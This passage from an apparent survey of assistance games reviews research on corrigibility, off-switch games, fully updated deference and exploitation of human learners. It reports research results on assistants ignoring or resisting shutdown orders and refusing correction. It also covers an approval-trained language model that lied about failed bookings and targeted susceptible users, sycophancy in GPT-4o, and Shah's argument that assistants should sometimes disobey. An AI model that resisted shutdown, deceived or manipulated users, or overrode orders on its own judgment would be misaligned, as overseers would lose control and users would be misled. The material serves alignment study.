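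In another version of the game, the assistant could either pick an option or let the human pick, so it had to give up a turn to see what the human would do. The trained assistants usually tried options for the human first, then watched what the human chose, then picked that option themselves. The best robot in the tea-or-coffee example follows the same sequence. Assistants trained for a noisily optimal human skipped the first phase, since a person who already knows what they want doesn't need to explore.

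### Watching a learner without knowing their rule

Other researchers have asked what an observer can infer from a learner's choices alone. The answer depends on how much the observer knows about how the person learns.

Guo, Agrawal and colleagues (2021), in *Learning from an Exploring Demonstrator*, assume that the observer knows the learner's algorithm. They prove that, for two common families of algorithms, the observer can then work out which option is best and how much worse the others are. This is possible because a learner soon gives up on a terrible option but keeps returning to one that is nearly the best. Someone who already knew the best option would always choose it, so the observer couldn't tell how much worse the others were.

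Good learners still reveal this slowly. The smallest error the observer can guarantee for an option shrinks with the square root of the number of times the learner tries it, so halving the error takes four times as many tries. The number of times an efficient learner tries a bad option grows only logarithmically with the number of rounds, so four times as many tries could take 100 million rounds instead of 100.

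In *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) reach a more pessimistic conclusion from a weaker assumption, that the learner's average regret falls to zero. A person who picks their best option from the first round onwards has no regret, whether the alternatives are worthless to them or just as good, so the observer can't recover more than a best option. The observer can recover all the rewards, up to a constant, if it knows that the learner is Boltzmann-rational, the value of β, and that the learner's estimates approach the truth fast enough. These results are consistent with those of Guo and colleagues, whose observer can infer more because it knows the learner's algorithm.

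An observer who knows less about the algorithm may only be able to learn what the person currently believes. *Learning from a Bandit Learner* (Petriconi, Menet and Vernade, 2026) shows how to estimate these beliefs for a family of learners who choose partly at random, even if the observer has only an approximate model of their policy. The observer must be able to estimate the probability of each choice in each round, and the method becomes unreliable once the learner picks the same option nearly every time. The learner's beliefs may also be wrong, so an assistant that acted on them could repeat their mistakes.

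A system that sees a user's choices instead of rewards also needs more recommendations to be confident it has found the best item. In *Learning the Optimal Recommendation from Explorative Users*, Yao, Li and colleagues (2021) study a user who rejects an item only when another is clearly better. For a typical user of this kind, cutting the system's risk of choosing the wrong item from 1% to 0.1% takes roughly ten times as many recommendations. If the system could see how much the user enjoyed each item, it would need only about 50% more.

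### A learner whose rule never changes

The human in the assistive bandit is still fixed in the sense used earlier, because the rule that turns their experience into suggestions never changes. In the simulations, the assistant is also trained using a known learning rule, even when that rule differs from the one the human follows.

The problem is manageable if the human's learning rule is known. Chan showed in 2017 that finding the best assistant is then a POMDP whose hidden state includes the human's memory as well as θ. After 50 rounds spread evenly over four options, the human could remember any of about 33,000 combinations of success counts, which helps explain why the later experiments used a trained neural network instead of an exact solution.

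The fixed rule also rules out some likely reactions. A win-stay, lose-shift human reveals every reward unintentionally, and continues to do so even if the assistant keeps ignoring their requests. A real person might start reporting their experiences on purpose, or might stop making suggestions. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues let both players choose how they learn, but their human knows θ. In *Towards Modeling and Influencing the Dynamics of Human Learning* (Tian, Tomizuka and colleagues, 2023), a robot plans its actions using a model of how its operator learns, so that it can help them operate it better.

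The model also assumes that θ never changes, so the assistant can affect what people know about their tastes but not the tastes themselves. It also assumes that the options stay the same whatever the human and assistant do, whereas a person who spends five years in the wrong career can't go back and start a different one at the same age.

In the retrospective, Chan still thinks it is important to model people who learn their preferences by experience, and considers the permanent failure with a greedy learner the paper's main result. But Chan worries that the setting may be "so simplified as to be uninteresting", and says the paper would have been much stronger with a simple application to real human data.

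*Human-AI Learning Performance in Multi-Armed Bandits* (Pandya, Huang and colleagues, 2018), written with two of Chan's co-authors, tested people in a related game. Here an algorithm made suggestions and a person chose, the reverse of the roles in Chan's game. Fifty-two people played games with six slot machines and 30 rounds. Their average regret was 23 when they played alone, and the best algorithm's was 22. People who received that algorithm's suggestions did better than people or the algorithm alone. Another algorithm was only one point worse than the best one when it played alone, but people did six points worse with its suggestions.

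Participants changed their minds on seeing a suggestion only about once in 30 rounds. But the suggestions affected their later choices, which couldn't happen with any of the five simulated learners, because those respond only to rewards. Some participants tried many machines early and then settled down, while others kept exploring at a steady rate. Each group tended to do best with an algorithm that explored as they did, so an assistant built around a single learning rule would probably misread one of the groups.

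## Deferring to a human who makes mistakes

When a person tells an assistant to stop, the assistant's plan may be bad, or the person may be making a mistake. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) reduces this problem to a small assistance game to show when an assistant would leave its off switch working.

The assistant has a plan that is worth U to the human. The human knows U, and the assistant has only a belief about it. The assistant moves first and has three options:

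- carry out the plan without asking, which earns U
- switch itself off, which earns 0
- announce the plan and wait, in which case the human either allows it (U) or switches the assistant off (0)

### Why a rational human keeps control

A rational human allows the plan if U is positive and stops it if U is negative, so waiting earns max(U, 0). If the assistant doesn't wait, it has to choose between the plan and switching off using only the average of its belief, which earns max(E[U], 0). The value of waiting is the difference:

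E[max(U, 0)] − max(E[U], 0)

This difference is never negative, because max(U, 0) is always at least U and at least 0, so its average is at least E[U] and at least 0. The difference is strictly positive whenever the assistant thinks the plan could be either good or bad, even if it is 99% sure that the plan is good.

The argument holds only if the human's decision depends on U. If the human pressed the switch at random, being switched off would give the assistant no information about the plan, and waiting would never beat the better of the other two options. *Human Control* (2023) gives four conditions that together guarantee proper shutdown in an assistance game, and one is that the human never requests an unnecessary shutdown.

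### How reliable the human has to be

Suppose the plan is worth +10 with probability 0.6 and −10 otherwise. Acting at once earns 6 − 4 = 2 on average, and waiting for a perfect human earns 6. If the human makes the wrong decision with probability e, waiting earns

0.6 × 10 × (1 − e) − 0.4 × 10 × e = 6 − 10e

which is more than 2 only if e is below 0.4. The limit falls as the assistant becomes more confident:

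| Chance that the plan is good | Acting at once | Waiting | Waiting is best if |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 2 | 6 − 10e | e is below 0.4 |
| 0.9 | 8 | 9 − 10e | e is below 0.1 |
| 0.99 | 9.8 | 9.9 − 10e | e is below 0.01 |

In every row the limit equals the chance that the plan is bad. The assistant defers only to a human who makes mistakes less often than it expects to make them itself, so the more certain it is, the more reliable the human must be. If it is completely certain, it won't defer to a human who has any chance of making a mistake.

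The limit also depends on the stakes. Write G for E[max(U, 0)], the expected gain from good plans, and L for E[max(−U, 0)], the expected loss from bad ones. Waiting then earns (1 − e)G − eL, against G − L for acting and 0 for switching off, so it is best if

e < min(G, L) / (G + L)

Neth (2025) gives an example in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* where this limit is very low. An assistant is considering an expensive hotel for its user, and thinks the booking is equally likely to be worth anything from −10 to 90. It is therefore 90% sure that the user would want the hotel, as in the second row of the table. But here G is 40.5 and L is only 0.5, so if the user's error rate is above about 1.2%, the assistant books without asking. Asking has little benefit because an unwanted booking loses the user only 5 on average, while a mistaken refusal loses 45.

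That calculation assumes that the user is equally likely to err whatever the hotel is worth. A Boltzmann-rational user approves the booking with probability 1/(1 + exp(−βU)), so they err mostly when the choice hardly matters. The assistant keeps asking such a user as long as β is above about 0.15, the point at which the user is wrong about 8% of the time. So if a user is wrong 5% of the time, the assistant leaves them in control if it assumes their errors follow the Boltzmann model, but not if it assumes the errors are spread evenly.

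Hadfield-Menell and colleagues derive a general formula for an assistant whose belief about U is a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ²:

value of waiting = σ² · E[π′(U)] − |μ| · P(correction)

Here π(U) is the probability that the human allows a plan worth U, and π′ is its slope, which measures how strongly the human's decision responds to the plan's value. A correction is any decision that overrides the assistant's best guess. The second term is the loss the assistant would expect if corrections came at random. The assistant does better by waiting if the human is responsive enough, and the assistant uncertain enough, for the first term to outweigh the second.

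A designer could make the assistant defer more by making it less certain than the evidence warrants. In Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' simulations, this made the assistant less useful, and the loss grew with the number of plans it had to choose from. More deference isn't always desirable either. In their example, a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool shouldn't give the child an off switch.

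Neth points out that deferring is different from learning. If the hotel user errs 2% of the time, the assistant is willing to hear their answer but will make the booking even if they say no. Whether it obeys depends on its prior. The game was supposed to spare designers from specifying people's preferences correctly, but Neth presumes that a correct prior over those preferences is just as hard to specify. An assistant might also refuse to defer to a perfect human if it gives extra weight to worst cases or isn't sure that it will update its beliefs properly, because such an agent can have reason to avoid even free information.

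### What an assistant gains by disobeying

The off-switch game has a single decision, but in *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) the human gives an order in every round. The assistant estimates θ from all the orders so far, then either follows the latest one or does something else. The paper defines the assistant's autonomy advantage as the extra reward it earns compared with always obeying.

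They prove that the best possible assistant always obeys if and only if the human is rational. If the human isn't, the assistant can combine evidence from many orders and notice when the latest one is probably a mistake. As it learns θ, it obeys less, until it follows only the orders that are best. An erratic human makes more mistakes for the assistant to correct, but also makes θ slower to learn.

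All this assumes that the assistant's model is right. Suppose it judges trains only by price and journey time, and has three to choose from. One is the cheapest and fastest, another is the most expensive and slowest, and the third is exactly halfway between them on both. No weighting of price and time makes the middle train the single best choice, so the assistant never has a reason to book it, even if the person orders it to because they want the view.

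In simulations with ten relevant features, an assistant that was missing some of them disobeyed too often and could do worse than one that always obeyed. An assistant with extra, irrelevant features obeyed more than it needed to but still did better than one that always obeyed. Milli and colleagues therefore recommend giving an assistant too many features rather than too few. In his thesis, Hadfield-Menell adds that an assistant with a missing feature keeps making bad choices indefinitely, however much data it gets.

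The assistant's behavior also depends on how it estimates θ. The best possible assistant starts from a prior, and if it underestimates how reliable the human is, it gives the prior too much weight relative to the orders. A simpler assistant ignores the prior and picks the θ that best explains the orders. A wrong β doesn't change how this assistant acts because it only rescales the estimate, as with the apples and pears. This assistant also obeys the first order whenever some θ would justify it, provided the designer lets θ be large enough.

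Milli and colleagues use that last property as a test. The assistant obeys for ten rounds and checks whether it would have chosen the same action using its model and each order alone. If it often wouldn't have, the model is probably missing something, and the assistant keeps obeying. In the simulations, this recovered some of the reward lost to missing features and did not reduce reward when none were missing. They advise erring on the side of obedience until models of people are better.

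### An error that no order can correct

Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, considers errors in the assistant's own code. In one game, the assistant chooses between a safe plan worth 1 and a risky plan that is equally likely to be worth 2 or −50. The human knows the risky plan's actual value. In 10% of games, a programmer's sign error makes the assistant value the −50 outcome at +54.

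The human can order a shutdown, worth 0, after the assistant starts the risky plan. A faulty assistant ignores the order. It can learn from the human which of the two cases it is in, but it values them at 2 and 54, so it prefers continuing to stopping in either case. Unlike the inference ceiling, this fault can't be overcome with more evidence. The error loses the human 50 in 5% of games, or 2.5 per game on average. Since the most anyone can win is 2, the human would be better off without the assistant.

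Hard-coding the assistant to obey shutdown orders solves this version. The human orders the safe plan and stops the assistant if it does anything else, which yields 0.9 on average. But if a route to the risky outcome bypasses the point where the human can stop the assistant, a faulty assistant will take it. Giving the assistant a large reward for shutting down makes a working assistant shut down as well. Compensating it for exactly what it expects to lose by shutting down works only if avoiding the switch slightly reduces its reward.

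Carey's worked examples all use a sign error in the reward function, though Carey notes that a wrong prior would cause the same problem. Suppose the ±10 plan has a 0.6 chance of being good and the human errs 5% of the time, so waiting would earn 5.5. An assistant that puts the chance at 0.99 acts at once and earns 2. An assistant with the right prior does the same if it believes the human errs 45% of the time.

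Carey also found a gap in the test that Milli and colleagues proposed. An assistant that can't tell two actions apart may predict the human's orders perfectly and still carry out the wrong one every time. If one of those actions is shutting down, the assistant will pass the test and never shut down. Carey would prefer a small shutdown module that is simple enough for engineers to verify and works even when the rest of the system is wrong. The assistant should also have no incentive to remove it. Carey doesn't show how to build such a system, but thinks it is feasible to describe one within the theory of assistance games.

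### Fully updated deference

In the off-switch game, the assistant can learn about U only by letting the human decide. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that with another source of information, it might disable the switch, find out what it needs to know, and then choose for itself. Eliezer Yudkowsky and others at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute developed this into an objection called the problem of fully updated deference:

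1. An uncertain assistant accepts shutdown because the human knows something it doesn't.
2. It could instead stay on and learn the same thing by watching people.
3. Once it has learned all it can, it has no further reason to defer.
4. If it can foresee this, it already has a reason to resist shutdown now.

The table above shows the third step on a small scale, since the tolerable error rate falls to zero as the assistant's confidence grows. This would be harmless if the assistant always ended up with the right values. *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) describes a hypothetical AI that plans to fill the universe with paperclips in humanity's favourite colour. It doesn't know the colour and will study people to find out. But its prior excludes the possibility that people don't want paperclips, so it can interpret a shutdown order only as evidence about the colour.

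Freedman and Gleave (2022), in *CIRL corrigibility is fragile*, show how the prospect of learning more can undermine shutdown even when the human is rational. Their game lasts 100 rounds and has two plans, one worth −1 and the other +1. The assistant proposes the bad plan and the human orders it to shut down. It drops the plan but stays on, because it can propose the other one in the next round. Letting the human also reply "wait" fixes this. The human can then use "wait" to ask for a different plan, so an order to shut down means that nothing else is worth trying.

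Rohin Shah, who has also written in favour of assistance games, replies that a good assistant should sometimes refuse an order. If a toddler in a rage wishes its parents dead, parents who care about the toddler don't comply. In Shah's view, people distrust machines that pursue a fixed goal because they expect the goal to be wrong, but an assistant with a correct model would take great care to get the goal right. A very powerful assistant with billions of years ahead of it could reasonably spend a thousand years settling one question about what people want.

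The reply works only if the model is correct, and those who raise the objection want an off switch in case it isn't. Shah concedes that there is little margin for error without an off switch, since a slightly wrong model of how people behave might lead to a slightly wrong goal, which could be enough to cause a catastrophe. But Shah doubts that a small error would produce a goal that permits killing people, because there is so much evidence that people don't want to die.

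An assistant with a wrong model of its user can also explain away the protest that should correct that model. In Gleave's example, an assistant is convinced that its user loves vanilla ice cream. When the user asks for chocolate, it concludes they are embarrassed by their plain tastes and serves vanilla. Still, the assistants that Freedman and Gleave studied mostly failed in milder ways. They stayed on when told to shut down, but were unlikely to go ahead with the plan the human had just rejected.

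## When a fixed or learning human can be exploited

The assistants in the previous section overrode people because they were wrong about what those people wanted. Even an assistant that understands a person perfectly can work against them if its payoff differs from theirs.

Write J for the reward the human can expect and U for whatever the assistant actually maximises. Hold the human's policy πᴴ fixed, and let b be the assistant policy that is best for the human, given what the assistant knows. The assistant exploits the human if it chooses another policy, a, for which

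U(πᴴ, a) > U(πᴴ, b) and J(πᴴ, a) < J(πᴴ, b)

and its gain depends on some predictable feature of πᴴ. The condition about predictability excludes plain theft, since an assistant that empties its user's bank account gains however the user behaves. The inequalities exclude help. The Minecraft assistant that saw one block broken and removed the others relied on a predictable habit, but used it to build the house the person wanted.

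"Exploitable" has another technical use in work on training language models. *AI Alignment through a Game-theoretic Lens* (Cai, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) surveys preference games in which a policy is exploitable if people would prefer a rival policy's answers, so the exploited party is an AI policy rather than a person.

### The same prediction, for and against the human

In rock-paper-scissors, a player gains a point for a win and loses one for a loss. Suppose a person plays rock half the time, and paper and scissors a quarter of the time each. A rival who knows this always plays paper, which beats rock half the time, loses to scissors a quarter of the time and otherwise ties. The person loses an average of 0.25 points per round to the rival.

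A rival can exploit almost any fixed strategy. If the person plays rock, paper and scissors with probabilities r, p and s, the rival earns on average r − s by playing paper, p − r by playing scissors and s − p by playing rock. These payoffs add up to zero, so unless all three are zero, at least one is positive and the rival can gain by playing that move. They are all zero only if the person plays each move a third of the time.

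Suppose instead that the other player gains a point whenever the person wins and loses one whenever the person loses. The prediction is the same, but the best response to someone who favours rock is now scissors, and the person gains 0.25 points per round. Someone who always plays rock loses every round against the rival and wins every round with the helper.

### Why a shared payoff removes the incentive

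An assistance game pays the assistant in the same way as the helper. The argument that this removes the incentive to exploit people has three premises:

1. The assistant's payoff is the human's whole reward, calculated from the true θ.
2. Nothing the assistant does can change θ.
3. The assistant's model of the human is correct, including its prior over what the human might want.

If all of these hold, U is the same as J, and the two inequalities in the definition contradict each other. This is true even if the human isn't rational, doesn't notice what the assistant is doing and doesn't adapt to it. This reasoning underlies the objection by Laidlaw and colleagues that RLHF, unlike an assistance game, can reward an assistant for fooling people.

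An assistant that always has the option of doing nothing is guaranteed to leave people no worse off on average, across all the goals they might have. But someone with an unusual goal can still end up worse off, like the person who wants a wide shape and gets an L.

Even a small change to the payoff can break the argument. Laidlaw and colleagues tried rewarding the assistant only for its own actions when one of their training algorithms performed poorly. The true plan of the house still determined every point, but they warn that such an assistant might have a reason to stop the human from building so that it could do the work itself. Suppose the pair would place 100 correct blocks together, 40 of them placed by the assistant. If the assistant could place 70 by keeping the human from placing any, its own score would rise by 30 while the house would have 30 fewer correct blocks. The danger remained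 hypothetical in the experiment, where the assistant trained this way built only 3.5% of the house.

If the assistant can change θ, it can gain by making people want things that are easier to provide (covered in a later section). An incorrect model of the human can cause harm even if the payoff is correct and θ never changes.

### A rater who likes confident answers

Suppose a person rates an assistant's answers. They want right answers but can't always check them, and they approve 80% of confident wrong answers but only 60% of careful right ones. If the assistant's objective is to maximize approval, it will give confident wrong answers. A more accurate model of the rater would only help it find answers the rater approves more often.

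An assistant rewarded according to θ uses the ratings as evidence instead. Suppose it knows that a confident tone multiplies the odds of this person's approval by six, whatever the answer says. An 80% approval rate means odds of 4 to 1, so without the confident tone the odds would be 4 to 6, or a 40% approval rate. The assistant concludes that the person values the careful answers more, and gives those.

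| | Actual approval | Tone removed, using the correct factor of 6 | Tone removed, using a wrong factor of 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confident wrong answers | 80% | 40% | 67% |
| Careful right answers | 60% | 60% | 60% |

In the last column, the designer knows that tone matters but underestimates its effect. The assistant infers that the person prefers the confident wrong answers, so it gives the same answers as the assistant rewarded for approval, even though the designer meant it to maximize the person's true reward.

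The choice changes when the factor for tone is about 2.7, the ratio between the odds of approval for the two kinds of answer (4 and 1.5). The usual Boltzmann model has no term for tone, which amounts to a factor of 1. More ratings wouldn't reveal the factor, so the designer has to assume it in advance, as with the effect of the shelf on the choice between apples and pears.

A wrong model therefore makes U differ from J again. The assistant maximises its estimate of the human's reward, and that estimate rises because the rater likes confidence, while the real reward falls.

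### Language models trained on approval

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, tested what a language model learns when it is rewarded for users' approval. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small, safety-trained model, and had it talk to users simulated by another language model, which also rated the replies from 1 to 10. In each round of training, they reinforced the top sixteenth of conversations and discouraged the bottom sixteenth, as a stand-in for thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

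Some users wanted help with a booking, but the booking tool always failed and the users couldn't see this. The model learned to tell them that the booking had succeeded, or to talk them out of booking. Other users described problems such as gambling or smoking, and some of them gave high ratings to replies that encouraged the habit. Even when only 2% of users gave such ratings, the model learned to encourage them while giving everyone else appropriate advice.

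In the main version of this test, the model could read a short profile that hinted at how easily each user was led. Williams and colleagues then removed the hints and gave susceptible users and the others the same opening messages, in equal numbers, so that the model could tell them apart only by talking to them. It behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with susceptible users and 20% of conversations with the others. In another version, susceptible users liked red and the others liked blue. The model learned to use this cue faster than it had learned to use signs of gullibility.

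The safeguards tested worked poorly. Mixing ordinary safety data into the training had little effect, even when it made up 75% of the data. Using another model to filter out harmful conversations helped in some settings, but in the booking test the model stopped lying and learned to steer users away from booking instead, which is harder to detect. Standard tests for toxicity and sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, often showed little change, and showed no difference from the original model when only 2% of users were susceptible.

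All of these users were fixed humans. The researchers also built the susceptible users, so the experiment shows that training can lead a model to find such people, but it doesn't measure how many there are.

### Evidence from real users

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, and the new version flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a reward signal. The company believes that this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Users who tried the update before its release seemed to like it, but some expert testers thought its behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI released it anyway and began withdrawing it three days later.

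Several things changed at once, so we can't tell from the episode how much the ratings contributed. OpenAI also doesn't report that the model singled out susceptible users. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it would give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction. Long-term satisfaction would probably be a better payoff than a quick thumbs-up, but it is still a form of approval.

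*Who's in Charge?* (2026) found a related pattern in feedback from users of Anthropic's chatbot, Claude. The researchers flagged a small share of conversations as potentially disempowering, and these received more thumbs-up ratings than usual. A preference model trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies also sometimes preferred the more disempowering ones. The researchers acknowledge that users may really want to defer to the AI. If so, the assistant would be giving people what they wanted, not exploiting them. The ratings would be the same in both cases, so they can't be used to tell which is true.

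Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out when training makes a bias in the ratings worse. In a standard idealisation of RLHF,

new probability of a reply ∝ old probability × exp(k × its reward)

where k measures how hard the training pushes towards high rewards. For the rater who likes confidence, let the reward be the logarithm of the odds of approval. Each unit of k then multiplies the odds of a confident wrong answer by about 2.7. If the original model gave one 20% of the time, the trained model does so 40% of the time when k = 1, 83% when k = 3 and 97% when k = 5.

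Shapira and colleagues prove that training makes a model agree more with a user's false belief exactly when the average of exp(k × reward) is higher for replies that agree than for replies that correct the user. When k is large, a few agreeing replies with extremely high rewards can cause this, even if corrections have the higher average reward.

To see how common such biases are, they generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting replies to each of many questions in which the user suggested a wrong answer. Publicly available reward models gave the agreeing replies a higher average score for roughly 30–40% of the questions. Choosing the best-scored reply from a larger set made the model agree with users more often on those questions and correct them more often on the rest. So optimising for human approval can also make a model more truthful, depending on what the raters reward.

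Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty from the reward for replies that agree with a false belief. They derive the smallest penalty that stops training from increasing agreement. In the example above, it is about 0.98, the gap between the two rewards. However, the designer must reliably detect when a user is wrong and when a reply agrees with them, and must know how strongly the ratings favour agreement. A correct human model would contain much of this information.

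Laidlaw and colleagues suggest a way to make θ the payoff for a language model. The designer would write task descriptions and have one model play a user who wants a particular task done. The assistant wouldn't see the description, but another model would, and it would judge at the end whether the assistant had completed the task. Fooling the simulated user would then earn no reward unless the assistant also fooled the judge. This is possible because the designer invents the users and so knows what they want. Real users have no such description, so the human model would still have to be accurate.

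### Whether learning protects the human

The raters and users so far have had habits that stay fixed however badly the assistant treats them. Someone who keeps losing might learn to respond differently. Deng, Schneider and Sivan (2019), in *Strategizing against No-regret Learners*, worked out how much this helps when two players with different payoffs play the same game many times. One player, the learner, adjusts to experience, while the other, the optimiser, plans around how the learner adjusts.

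The learner's regret is the difference between what it earned and what it would have earned by playing the best single action in every round. A learner is called no-regret if its average regret per round falls to zero as the game goes on, whatever the optimiser does. In rock-paper-scissors, this fully protects the learner, because the optimiser's average winnings also fall to zero.

It protects less when the players' interests only partly conflict. Suppose a service earns money whenever a user relies on its advice, and earns more if the advice is cheap and bad. The service's payoff comes first in each cell:

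| | User relies on the advice | User works alone |
|---|---|---|
| Good advice | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
| Bad advice | 2, −1 | 0, 0 |

If the service gives good advice with probability q, relying on it earns the user q − (1 − q), which is positive when q is above one half. The service therefore does best by giving good advice just over half the time. The user then relies on it and gains almost nothing, while the service earns almost 1.5 per round. This is the service's Stackelberg value, the most it can earn by committing to a policy first.

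Deng and colleagues prove that an optimiser can get arbitrarily close to its Stackelberg value against any no-regret learner, provided that none of the learner's actions is weakly dominated. The optimiser only has to repeat the same policy until the learner finds the best response.

So the service can exploit even a user who learns well. If it always gave good advice, both would earn 1. Learning keeps the user from doing worse than they would alone, but the service captures nearly all of the benefit above that. If the service's payoff were the user's reward, the same theorem would imply a good outcome for the user, because the Stackelberg value would then be the highest reward the two could earn together.

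### Misleading a learner with its own experience

Against some learners, an optimiser can earn more than its Stackelberg value. Deng and colleagues show this for mean-based learners, which rarely choose an action whose total payoff so far is clearly below the best. Several popular no-regret algorithms work this way. This is a version of their example, with the optimiser's payoff first:

| | Left | Middle | Right |
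|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 0, 0.1 | −2, −1 | −2, 0 |
| Bottom | 0, −1 | −2, 1 | 2, 0 |

The optimiser wants to play Bottom while the learner plays Right. If it commits to playing Bottom more than half of the time, though, the learner's best response is Middle. Its Stackelberg value is 0. But in a game of 1,000 rounds it can change its behaviour halfway through:

1. For 500 rounds the optimiser plays Top. For the learner, the total for Left climbs to 50, the total for Right stays at 0 and the total for Middle falls to −500. The learner plays Left and the optimiser earns nothing.
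2. The optimiser switches to Bottom. Left now loses a point per round, so after about 50 rounds its total is back to 0 and the learner moves to Right.
3. For the remaining 450 rounds, the optimiser earns 2 per round. Middle would now earn the learner a point each time, but its total is so low that it catches up only as the game ends.

The optimiser earns about 900 and the learner earns 0 overall. The learner has no regret, because no single action played throughout would have earned it more.

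For simplicity, this learner always plays the action with the highest total. In other games, an opponent could make such a predictable learner regret its choices. But *The Economics of No-Regret Learning Algorithms* (Hartline, 2026) explains that mean-based no-regret learners behave similarly in this game but change actions more gradually.

A stricter measure, swap regret, reveals the learner's mistake. It compares each action with the alternatives over only the rounds in which the learner played that action. In the 450 rounds when the learner played Right, Middle would have earned it 450 points. A no-swap-regret learner's average swap regret falls to zero. After moving to Right, such a learner would judge Right on new evidence, soon find that Middle was better and switch. The optimiser would then lose 2 points per round.

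Deng and colleagues prove that, in the long run, an optimiser can't earn more than its Stackelberg value per round against a no-swap-regret learner. Each action this learner plays must be close to a best response to the optimiser's average behaviour over the rounds in which the learner plays it. The Stackelberg value is the most the optimiser can earn against a best response, so the optimiser can't earn noticeably more per round in any of these groups of rounds. According to *Learning to Play Against Unknown Opponents* (2024), the optimiser's best long-run plan is to play its Stackelberg policy in every round.

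*Strategizing against Learners in Bayesian Games* (2022) proves that for any learner whose swap regret stays high, there is a game in which an optimiser can earn more than its own Stackelberg value. For a learner with only two actions, like the user of the advice service, no regret implies no swap regret.

An optimiser can exploit even a no-swap-regret learner while it is still learning. In a game that Hartline describes, choosing the action the optimiser prefers loses the learner at most 0.01 per round and can gain the optimiser 1. If the learner's average regret is still 0.005, the optimiser can earn 0.5 per round, although its Stackelberg value is 0. A person might never bother to correct such a small loss.

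The theorem also assumes that neither player has private information, whereas in an assistance game only the human knows θ. Hartline notes that games with private information require a stronger condition than no swap regret. In one such game, a buyer privately knows what an item is worth to them and uses a mean-based rule to decide what to bid. The seller can manipulate this buyer into giving up the entire benefit of the trade.

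Some results are more favourable to the human. *Playing against no-regret players* (2022) gives an example in which an optimiser facing two learners gets less than its Stackelberg value. *Is Learning in Games Good for the Learners?* (2023) shows that a player can secure their own Stackelberg value if the opponent keeps using a no-swap-regret rule. A person might therefore gain more by committing to a fixed policy than by adapting to an assistant that learns in this way.

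All of these learners see at least what their own actions earned. But a user of the advice service who can't tell good advice from bad has no such feedback to learn from. If they keep relying on the service, it can give bad advice every time, earning 2 per round while the user loses 1. The users in Williams and colleagues' booking test similarly couldn't tell they had been misled, at least until they arrived and found they had no booking.

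## When an assistant that shares the goal withholds information

The users in the booking test couldn't see what the assistant had done, and the assistant gained from this because the researchers rewarded it for approval. *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2025) considers an assistant that shares the human's goal and identifies three reasons for it to still hide things, all of which work in the human's favour.

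### A game in which neither player sees everything

In the basic assistance game, both players see the whole state and only θ is private. A partially observable assistance game adds Ωᴴ and Ωᴬ, the sets of observations the human and the assistant can receive, and O, the probability of each pair of observations given the new state and both actions. Each player's policy can use only what that player has seen and done. Since both can receive private information at every step, the imaginary coordinator no longer simplifies the problem, and finding an optimal joint policy is as hard as in a general Dec-POMDP.

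Suppose an assistant is installing CUDA, software for running calculations on Nvidia's graphics chips, on a remote machine. The installation works half the time, and the machine keeps a log only if the assistant turns logging on first. The human then decides whether to run an experiment, which earns 1 if CUDA is there and loses 2 if it isn't. Without a log, the experiment is worth −0.5 on average, so the human doesn't run it and earns nothing. With a log, they run it only after a success and earn 0.5 on average. The best assistant therefore turns logging on, even though this exposes its failures.

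Emmons and colleagues define interference by comparing signals. One signal is more informative than another if someone who has the first could produce the second from it without knowing the state, but not the other way round. For example, an exact temperature is more informative than a rounded one, because you can round the exact temperature but can't recover it from the rounded one. They call an action, such as leaving the log off, observation-interfering if the assistant has another action with the same effect on the world and the same immediate reward that gives the human a more informative signal.

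Emmons and colleagues prove that if the assistant sees nothing the human doesn't, some optimal joint policy contains no interfering actions. The human can also take everything they see at face value.

### Hiding what won't work

The result changes when the assistant has private information. Suppose the human wants to install one of ten versions of CUDA. They will see a list of the available versions, but only the assistant knows which ones are compatible with the machine's other software. The assistant can't send a message, but it can remove versions from the list before the human sees it. Installing a version that is both available and compatible gives a reward of 1, and anything else gives 0.

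The assistant has 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible actions, and all of them interfere except leaving the list alone. The best policy is to remove every incompatible version, so that whatever the human picks will work. If one of four available versions is compatible, removing the other three raises the human's chance of picking it from 25% to 100%. Every optimal joint policy in this game requires interfering actions, even though the human plays perfectly.

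The assistant wouldn't need to hide anything if it could tell the human which versions work. Emmons and colleagues prove that if the assistant has a free and unlimited channel to the human, every game has an optimal joint policy without interfering actions. They still expect interference to matter in practice, because messages take time to read and people can misunderstand them.

*The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2025) studies a version of the off-switch game in which the human and the assistant may see different things. More communication never lowered the reward the pair could expect from optimal play, but limited communication could make the assistant defer to the human less, reducing the human's control.

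### Single actions and whole policies

The shortened list seems to break a standard rule of decision theory. Free information never hurts a rational person who decides alone, because they can always ignore it, so taking items off a list should never help.

Withholding information helps here because the assistant's choice of what to remove also carries information. The full list shows which versions are available but not which are compatible. The shortened list shows which versions are both available and compatible, provided the human knows how the assistant shortened it. Nobody could produce either list from the other, so the shortened one isn't less informative. It would be less informative if the assistant removed versions at random.

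Emmons and colleagues therefore also define interference for whole policies. A policy interferes if, at some step, another policy would have the same effects and rewards but give more information to a human who knows whichever policy the assistant follows. By this definition, even doing nothing can interfere, for example when an assistant knows a door is locked and could show this to the human by trying to open it.

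They prove that every game has an optimal joint policy without interference at this level. The argument resembles the one for a single person:

1. Take an optimal joint policy in which the assistant's policy interferes, and replace that policy with the more informative one.
2. The human can turn the richer signal back into the poorer one, as with rounding a temperature, and then act as before. The pair earns the same reward.
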